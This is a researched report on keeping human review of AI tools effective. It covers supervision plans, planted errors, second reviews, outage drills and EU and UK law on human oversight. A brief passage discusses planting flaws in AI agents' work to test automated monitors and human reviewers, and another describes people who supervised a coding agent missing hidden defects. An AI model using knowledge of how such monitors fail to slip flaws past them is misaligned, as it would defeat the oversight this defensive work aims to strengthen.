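An organisation should start by listing everything its present supervision does, including what no job description mentions. To find this out, someone needs to watch the work and ask staff what they notice as they do it. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) suggests that professionals with an AI tool may ask colleagues for advice less often, and so miss conversations they would have learned from. The paper is an opinion piece and has no data on how often this happens, but those conversations belong on the list because nobody will notice if they stop. The organisation then notes beside each item whether the tool does all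 of it, part of it or none of it.

The organisation then states in writing which checks stay, who does them and when. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that human oversight "does not arise incidentally" and needs people with an explicit assignment and training. Their framework separates correcting individual outputs from watching how the system performs over time, and both need a named person. The wards with Oxevision had a written rule, but it was not enough. The organisation should also ask staff after a few weeks how they really use the tool, which is how the German researchers discovered that radiologists were switching software.

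Staff should make scheduled checks at the set time even if the tool has raised no alerts, and a visit prompted by an alert shouldn't count as a scheduled check. If a check requires judgement, the person should record theirs before seeing the tool's answer. PRAIM and the third-reader study support this order, but neither compared it with showing the answer first, and experiments in which people decided first had mixed results.

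Staffing should stay the same until the results are known. The best evidence for this is the flight simulation in which people missed the automation's failures only when they had other tasks. England's EDITH trial of AI in breast screening, which began in November 2026, is similarly cautious. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will read every image, and the health service will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective (张, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026).

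Organisations that buy tools because they are short of staff may struggle to keep every existing check. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%. But a tool may not ease a shortage quickly, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that the one in EDITH won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. An organisation that can't maintain its existing checks should compare the tool with what staff manage now, because the schedule on paper may include checks that nobody has time to make.

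The organisation should also cap how many outputs or alerts one person reviews in a shift. Testers of a coding agent refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which supports having a limit, but no experiment gives the right number for other work. The cap has to include new tasks that the tool creates, such as the extra arbitrations in London. When the count exceeds the cap, the organisation should add staff or change the tool's threshold, instead of leaving people to mute alerts themselves.

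Finally, the organisation sets conditions for withdrawing the tool before anyone has become attached to it. These should cover both how well the tool performs and how well people still check, which audits or planted errors can measure. A tool's performance elsewhere is an unreliable guide to how it will perform locally. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live test of Google's tool at 12 British sites, where the new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold for raising an alarm. The software used in PRAIM was updated ten times during the study, and three of those updates changed the AI models, so a major update should trigger at least part of the test again.

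### A care home adds night-time sensors

A hypothetical care home has 40 residents on two floors. Three carers work from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., which gives 30 hours of staff time a night. They make five rounds, two hours apart, and spend an average of three minutes with each resident per round, so the rounds take ten of those hours. Other duties and breaks take 16 hours, leaving four spare.

The manager is considering bed sensors that send an alert when a resident gets up. They cost £20 per room per month. Each resident would set off an average of 1.5 alerts a night, and each alert would take four minutes to answer. Staff time costs £16 an hour.

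A senior carer shadows two night shifts and finds that carers do much more on their rounds than look for people who have fallen. They turn residents who can't turn themselves, notice a wet bed or a new cough, and sit for a minute with someone who is awake and frightened. The sensors do none of this, so the home keeps all five rounds and tries the sensors on one floor for 12 weeks, with the other floor for comparison.

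| Step | What the home does | Hours | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the present supervision | Senior carer shadows two shifts and writes up the list | 20 | £320 | Judgement |
| Put the checks in writing | Manager names who does each round and trains 12 night staff | 15 | £240 | Judgement |
| Keep rounds independent | Carers visit every room on schedule, whatever the sensors show | 0 extra | £0 | Partly studies of screening, partly judgement |
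| Hold staffing steady | The same three carers answer about 30 alerts a night | 168 | £2,688 | Laboratory experiments; the 12 weeks are judgement |
| Cap the reviews | Manager checks weekly that no carer exceeds 15 alerts a night | 6 | £96 | Experiments support a cap; the number is judgement |
| Set conditions for withdrawal | Deputy compares the records with corridor footage for one random night a week | 18 | £288 | Judgement, modelled on trial design |
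| Rent the sensors | 20 rooms for three months | – | £1,200 | – |
| **Total** | | **227** | **£4,832** | |

Answering alerts accounts for more than half of the total, and that time comes out of the carers' spare hours. The home will withdraw the sensors if carers miss more than 5% of scheduled visits in any fortnight, or take longer than ten minutes to reach the resident after more than 5% of alerts. These limits are judgements too, and another home could reasonably choose stricter ones.

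A small organisation can't judge the tool by counting falls. If each floor has about one fall a week at night, chance alone will produce a difference of five or more between the floors about a third of the time. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women for a similar reason. The organisation has to measure whether people are still making their checks and answering alerts, and rely on larger studies to learn whether the tool prevents harm.

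The manager might still be tempted to cut the rounds from five to two. Suppose that the sensors detect 90% of falls and carers arrive within five minutes when they answer an alert. If the sensors miss a fall or no carer answers the alert, the resident waits for the next round, on average one hour with five rounds and two and a half hours with two.

| Average wait after a fall | Carers answer every alert | Carers answer half the alerts |
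|---|---|---|
| Sensors and five rounds | 11 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Sensors and two rounds | 20 minutes | 85 minutes |

Without sensors, residents who fall wait an average of 60 minutes for help. With sensors and two rounds, the average wait would be much shorter if carers answered every alert, although the one in ten residents whom the sensors miss could lie on the floor for up to five hours. If carers answered only half the alerts, the average wait would be longer than 60 minutes with two rounds, but shorter with five.

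Cutting three rounds would save six hours a night, or £35,040 a year. Sensors for the whole home would cost £9,600, leaving a saving of £25,440 if nobody spent time answering the alerts. Answering 60 alerts a night takes four hours, which costs £23,360 a year and would reduce the saving to £2,080.

If the rounds and the responses hold up for 12 weeks, the home could reasonably test a smaller cut. Before the home drops the 2 a.m. round, carers could spend a month recording everything they find on it that the sensors did not report. If they record nothing, that would be a fair argument for dropping the round on one floor first. If they record problems such as wet beds or frightened residents, the manager would know what the home would miss without the round.

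## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still review?

An organisation can use corridor footage to check whether a carer visited a room, but it often has only a signature as evidence that a doctor reviewed an AI-drafted note. The signature looks the same whether or not the doctor read the note properly.

At a children's hospital in Sydney, policy required two nurses to check most medicines independently, without telling each other what to expect. Observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses covered by the rule. Two nurses completed a check on 93.5% of them, so sign-off records would have made compliance look high. But the nurses checked independently for only 36 doses (1%). In the other completed checks, one nurse had told the other something about what to expect. Errors, which included any departure from the prescription or hospital policy, were about as common with a double-check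 (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71).

### Override rates

The override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that reviewers reject or change. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override 2%, they catch at most 40% of the errors. If half of those overrides reject or change correct outputs, reviewers catch only 20%. The organisation needs to know the tool's error rate to work this out, because perfect reviewers would also override 2% if the tool were wrong in only 2% of cases.

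Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will be abused again. Officers can change the risk score, but they keep it in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas concluded that the decision was "being left to an algorithm". The Markup cautioned in *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) that the audit relied on limited data, but officials later gave the New York Times the same figure, in a report held by the AI Incident Database.

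The 95% figure doesn't show whether officers were deferring too much. According to the New York Times, about 8% of women scored as being at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. Not all of those scores were mistakes, because a low risk is not zero, and nobody knows how many a careful officer would have raised. To find out, someone would have to reassess a sample of the files without seeing the scores.

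ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests that an override rate below 5% may be a sign of rubber-stamping where some disagreement is expected. Making 5% a fixed target would be harmful, because if a tool is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers can reach 5% only by rejecting correct answers. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that a high correction rate isn't necessarily desirable, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, though the cause could be a change in either the tool or the reviewers.

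### Time spent per case

Very short review times are good evidence of a problem. A 600-word note takes about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a doctor who signs it after five seconds hasn't read it.

A long review time is much weaker evidence of a proper review. The doctor may have left the note open while answering the phone. In the circuit-board experiment, students who followed a robot spent about as long looking as students working alone, but found fewer of the defects the robot had missed.

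*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people supervising a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they were much better at finding defects on some than on others.

### Planted errors at airports

Planted errors are known mistakes that an organisation puts into reviewers' work to measure how many they catch. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors, before modern baggage screening. Airports provide the longest-running example. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the British company has supported the UK's programme for more than 20 years.

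Software adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of about 1–4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the screen immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with that image removed.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The researchers compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher than another on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

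Planted images therefore help to distinguish better screeners from worse ones. But screeners found a larger share of planted images than of real items, so someone who catches 90% of planted threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

### Do screeners learn to recognise the images?

Some planted images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the solid heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

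These flaws seem to inflate scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same team had another 83 screeners search the images and estimated that the flaws raised detection by about 1 percentage point overall. Leaving out the bags with little in them, which are easy to search, lowered detection by about 10 points. An organisation that plants errors should therefore worry more about making them too easy than making them look slightly odd.

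Screeners may also remember images they have seen before. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Average scores rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or more familiar with the images. A hospital that reused the same 20 wrong doses would probably have this problem within months.

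Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students search for rare letters on a screen. Planting extra targets made the students better at finding the real ones. But when students searched for two letters and only one of them was planted, they became no better at finding the other.

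A hospital that tests its doctors by planting only wrong doses may make them better at catching wrong doses but overestimate how well they catch invented symptoms. It should plant several kinds of error, especially omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. People may miss different things than software does, but they also have trouble noticing what a document leaves out.

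When software and people both check the work, the organisation should count the flaws each of them catches separately. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents and measuring the share that neither automated monitors nor people find. That share measures how well the two checks work together, but it can be low even when the human check is failing. If the monitors catch 95 of 100 planted flaws and people catch one of the other five, the share missed is only 4%, even though people missed 80% of the flaws the monitors left.

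### How many planted errors are enough?

To detect a fall in the catch rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, an organisation needs about this many errors in each period:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p̄* is the average of the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 60%, which would double the number of missed errors, the formula gives 82.

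The organisation could use the tool's own errors instead, but then someone would have to check every case fully to find them. The last column is based on an assumed error rate of 1% of cases.

| Catch rate falls from 80% to | Planted errors per period | Fully checked cases per period |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 294 | 29,400 |
| 60% | 82 | 8,200 |
| 50% | 39 | 3,900 |

At five minutes each, 8,200 full checks would take 683 hours. A department that reviews 3,000 notes a month could plant errors in 1% of them and reach 82 planted errors in less than three months. It would need more planted errors if a few people reviewed most of them, because one person's results tend to be similar. A small team can detect only a large fall unless it waits longer.

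### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person examines a random sample of finished cases without seeing the tool's answer or the original reviewer's decision. A third person can settle disagreements. The sample must include cases in which the original reviewer agreed with the tool, because any tool errors the reviewer accepted will be among them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for this reason.

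This method can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. It also estimates the tool's error rate, which the organisation needs to interpret its override rate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar check of randomly selected AI outputs at companies that use AI for research, which would record how serious each defect is and how long it took to discover.

The main weakness of second reviews is that errors are rare. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, 500 second reviews will include only about five errors, far too few to measure what share of errors the reviewers catch.

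The second reviewer will also miss some errors, but the organisation can still estimate the original reviewers' catch rate. If second reviewers find 40 errors in the sample over several years, and the original reviewers had already caught 28 of them, the estimated catch rate is 28 ÷ 40, or 70%. The true rate is lower if both tend to miss the same difficult errors. The estimate is worthless if the second reviewers know what the first ones decided, and the Sydney nurses show how easily people share that information even when the rules forbid it.

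### Testing people with and without the tool

An organisation can give reviewers a set of cases with known answers, let them use the tool on half the cases and switch it off for the rest. It should also score the tool alone to find out whether the reviewers add anything.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a measure that takes account of false alarms as well as the catch rate:

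*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct cases rejected)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. If a person and an automated checker contribute independent information, and the person combines it well, the square of their combined *d′* is the sum of the squares of their separate *d′* values.

In an invented example from Gan and Gan, people working alone catch 50% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct cases, which gives a *d′*² of 2.71. The checker has a *d′*² of 6.25, so alone it would catch about 80% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Together they should reach 8.96, which means catching 91% of errors at that rate. If people using the checker catch only 80%, they are adding nothing to it.

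The reviewers may be deferring to the checker, but there are other possible reasons. They and the checker may notice the same errors, or the checker may show only "pass" or "fail", without information that the reviewers could have used. People also tend to try harder when they know they are being tested. The test has to be fairly large, because even with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, *d′* has a standard error of about 0.25.

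### Outage drills

An outage drill tests whether the organisation can work without the tool, including whether it has enough staff and whether they can find the information they need. *Human review*, audit guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests having a fallback and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the system.

Good results with the tool on are not enough to show that reviewers still review. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with an excellent checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed, because staff had stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures come from a model with invented inputs, but a hospital could measure its own rates in a drill.

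A drill announced weeks ahead will probably make the organisation look better prepared than it is, since managers can bring in extra staff. A one-hour drill can't show how people would cope on the third day of an outage. A tool may also fail because the work has changed, leaving staff to handle unfamiliar cases without it. During a drill, the tool can keep running in the background, hidden from staff, so that someone can step in if they miss something dangerous.

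### Taking a baseline

A catch rate of 60%, measured one year after installation, doesn't show that the tool made reviewers less careful, because they might have caught only 60% of errors before. ThinkTech suggests comparing later override rates with those from the first weeks of use, but people may be unusually careful with a new tool. Measuring the catch rate before the tool is installed gives a better baseline.

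Before installing the tool, the organisation can test how well reviewers catch the kinds of error it makes by planting them in work that people have written. It can also record how long reviews take and how many scheduled checks staff complete. It should assign the planted errors at random to the periods before and after installation, so that it doesn't mistake a harder set of errors for worse reviewing. If the tool is already in use, a team that hasn't received it yet can provide a rough comparison.

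### Planting errors safely

A wrong dose planted in a live medication chart could kill someone, whereas the bombs planted in airport screening are only images on a screen. The safest approach is to plant errors in copies of closed cases and mix those into the queue. If reviewers would recognise the copies, the organisation can plant errors in current work, provided the software holds each case after sign-off and removes the error whether or not the reviewer caught it. A reviewer then has to check the restored case, as airport screeners check the bag once the fake image is gone.

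Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted errors and confirm at the end of each shift that none remain. Urgent cases should be exempt, because even a short delay could do harm. Some work needs a different test. For example, a psychiatric ward can't stage an emergency with a real patient, but it can set off an alert from an empty room and time the response.

Buser and colleagues warn that removing a planted image can create a risk, because screeners who only ever encounter planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once they know it contains no planted image. They recommend continuing covert tests for this reason, and because planted images can't test a manual bag search.

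### Fairness to staff

Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, why it does so and what it will do with the results, but not when the errors will appear. Under EU rules, airport screeners who score below a minimum must have extra training. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

An individual screener's score is often too imprecise to support decisions about that person. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In the earlier years, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions that affect an individual, they recommend at least 0.8. In the last six months of the study, reaching 0.8 took 324 images per screener, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

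Most workplaces will have too few planted errors to judge each reviewer reliably. If ten reviewers share 82 planted errors, each sees about eight. Someone whose true catch rate is 80% has a one-in-five chance of catching five or fewer of those eight, which would look like a serious decline. The organisation should therefore judge the team by its combined score and use individual results only for feedback, unless it has much more data on the person.

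### When the catch rate falls

The score may fall because the latest planted errors were harder or because an update changed how the tool displays its answers. If neither explains the fall, the organisation should test whether reviewers catch the same kinds of error with the tool switched off. If they do, they still have the skill but are relying too heavily on the tool, so a refresher course is unlikely to help. If they don't, they may need training, or the check may be too hard for anyone to do well.

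The timing of the misses can also suggest a remedy. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites an airport study in which detection of planted images fell after ten minutes when workload was high. An organisation that finds a similar pattern should try shorter sessions or fewer cases before it blames individual reviewers.

While it investigates, the organisation should assign an independent second reviewer to the cases where an error would do the most harm. It should also recheck a sample of the work signed off since the last good score. The ICO suggests manual reviews when automated decisions fall below an agreed standard, and organisations could apply the same rule when human checks fall below one.

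Reviewers who have lost the skill may need supervision before they work alone again. American nuclear reactor operators who work too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume their duties. Gan and Gan suggest a similar rule for people who do too little unaided checking.

If the catch rate still doesn't recover, the organisation has to decide whether the tool is accurate enough to use with almost no human checking. If it isn't, the organisation should withdraw it.

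## What does the law ask of the human reviewer?

The EU's AI Act requires that people be in a position to supervise a tool effectively, which it calls "human oversight". Under UK data protection law, the test is whether a person played a real part in a decision about someone. Neither law sets a minimum share of a tool's errors that reviewers must catch.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits, as well as AI that serves a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A tool that only drafts meeting notes would probably fall outside the rules.

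Article 14 puts its duties on the provider, the company that develops the tool. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias.

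The deployer, the organisation that uses the tool, has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk. The Act doesn't define how much support is enough. A reviewer with 200 cases an hour arguably has too little, but the article sets no caseload limit.

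Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be long enough for a rejected job applicant, but a patient whose cancer is found two years after a clear mammogram would need the logs to be kept for much longer, which would depend on another law or the hospital's own policy.

The law requires a second reviewer only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule is demanding on paper, but both people start from the tool's match, and the Sydney nurses showed how rarely a two-person check stays independent. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone losing their liberty, the requirement does not apply if it is considered disproportionate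 under EU or national law.

### When the duties apply

Neither article applies yet. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing both articles. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

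The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, so providers still have no agreed specification for effective supervision.

The same law softened a duty already in force. Providers and deployers of any AI system must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that this understanding was sufficient.

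### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

A human signature doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score itself counts as an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it, even if a bank employee formally decides whether to grant the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules, make its reviewers aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

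Regulators can impose large fines under this rule. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, the second-largest penalty under European privacy law (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer ratings, and the drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber has appealed. The authority found that no person had been involved in the decisions, so the case is weak evidence of how regulators would treat a reviewer who approves everything.

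The UK moved away from the EU's approach on 5 February 2026, when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. The regulator describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

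Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 2026, sets out what a reviewer should do for the involvement to be meaningful:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
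- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. In one of the regulator's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. A manager who approved every warning without looking at the data would fail the last criterion, and the organisation would be making automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires.

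This lets an organisation admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards, instead of using a reviewer who only signs off on its decisions. The human intervention is the weak point, because the person who handles a complaint usually knows what the software decided and can be swayed by it, just as the first reviewer might have been.

Practice seems to lag behind the guidance. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The details of the guidance may also change. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, and Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that a statutory code on AI and automated decisions was still being prepared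 in October.

### Can anyone prove that a reviewer was biased?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and training, which also affect the bias. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias. They think courts could read it together with Article 14 and hold deployers responsible for the causes they control. Otherwise, a provider might treat a paragraph in the manual as enough to meet the duty. General warnings of that sort cut errors by almost half in one experiment and hardly at all in the next.

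Enforcement is even harder because awareness is a state of mind, and a reviewer who is fully aware of automation bias can still show it. A court usually has only one bad decision to examine, which is too little to establish a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think rerunning the work as an experiment afterward would be too slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would look at what reviewers had been told and check the timestamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

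The cost would be much lower if the organisation had already been planting errors to test its reviewers, because it could then show what share they caught before and after the tool arrived. But a low catch rate would also help anyone suing the organisation, so without a legal duty to measure it, a cautious lawyer might advise against doing so.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and an AI tool selects four men and three women for interview. The provider defines a result as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men, a threshold that EU discrimination law doesn't use. Here it is 75%, so the result fails, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepts the list might be deferring to the tool, or might reasonably think that a difference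 of one person proves nothing.

A duty aimed only at over-reliance could also make tools worse. A provider that fears a fine might add caveats to every answer, and reviewers might then reject more correct answers. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to distrust algorithms. Such standards could adapt as the evidence changes, but it is still uncertain which remedies work.

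### Can a human reviewer make a bad tool look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do the supervision the policies assign to them. He also argued that, by assuming people can, the policies give governments a reason to adopt tools that would otherwise look too unreliable or too controversial. The agency can answer any criticism of the tool by pointing to the human who has the final say, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

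The first claim is too strong if it means that reviewers are useless. Radiologists acting as second readers found 38% of the cancers the first reader had missed, and German dermatologists mostly kept their correct answers when the AI disagreed. The claim is much more convincing when applied to policies that assume reviewers will catch nearly everything. The second claim is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without the promise of human review. A government may also adopt a bad tool while openly removing human review, as happened with Robodebt.

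Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed human supervision works, before adopting a tool. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the agency's case. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this shift to "institutional oversight" promising. This approach would suit a national benefits system better than a care home buying bed sensors, because a care home could not realistically hold a public vote.

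The best reply to Green is that even an imperfect duty changes what happens inside an organisation. If the law requires reviewers to have training and support, a manager can cite that requirement when arguing for a budget. Investigators can examine logs and records of human involvement, and question a named supervisor. On Chelmer Ward, a written policy did not keep staff making their rounds, but the inquest jury could judge them against it.

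That reply works only if regulators look beyond the paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that when asked to show human oversight, teams "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough". A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has the time or ability to catch an error. A regulator could combine Green's demand for evidence with the legal duty by asking deployers to measure and report the share of errors their reviewers catch.

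### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Reviewers also have to think about what happens to them personally if they are wrong. In a 2025 paper, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a patient's illness. In two separate experiments, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 read about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found.

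| Share who sided with the patient | No AI | AI also missed it | AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors were much harsher when the AI had been right, but agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the differences between the first two columns could be due to chance. Some participants also learned how often the AI made errors, which tended to make them more lenient.

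In a real trial, jurors deliberate, hear experts from both sides and take instructions from a judge, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. But a change in individual opinions can produce a larger change in how juries lean. If 12 jurors formed their views independently at the brain-bleed rates, a majority would start out against the radiologist in about 39% of juries when the AI had also missed the bleed, and in about 92% when the AI had flagged it.

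A radiologist may think an AI mark on a scan is a false alarm. If she dismisses it and is wrong, the log will show that the software warned her. If she accepts it and is wrong, the patient has an unnecessary scan or biopsy, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. If she dismisses it and is right, she gets no credit. Her safest course is to agree with the mark even when her own judgement is better. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call this automation bias, because she is protecting herself, but the effect on the patient is the same.

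The experiments don't show that she would also agree when the AI calls a scan clear. In that case, overruling it is the cautious choice because it leads to more tests. But an earlier study suggests a broader incentive to agree. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not improve their judgement of the doctor in the same way.

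An organisation can reduce this pressure by promising to support reviewers who record a sound reason for overruling the tool. It should also keep figures on the tool's false alarms, because Bernstein's results suggest that jurors take them into account. Lawmakers can move some of the liability to the tool's maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence about it.

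### Blame and control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

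One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument. The English presumption that computers work correctly also pushes blame toward the person at the keyboard, who becomes the most likely explanation for any error.

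Elish's argument rests on case studies, so it can't show how often this happens. The nearest person is also sometimes at fault. The operator of Uber's test car should have been watching the road, but Uber had removed safeguards that might have made up for her lapse. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the operator was later convicted.
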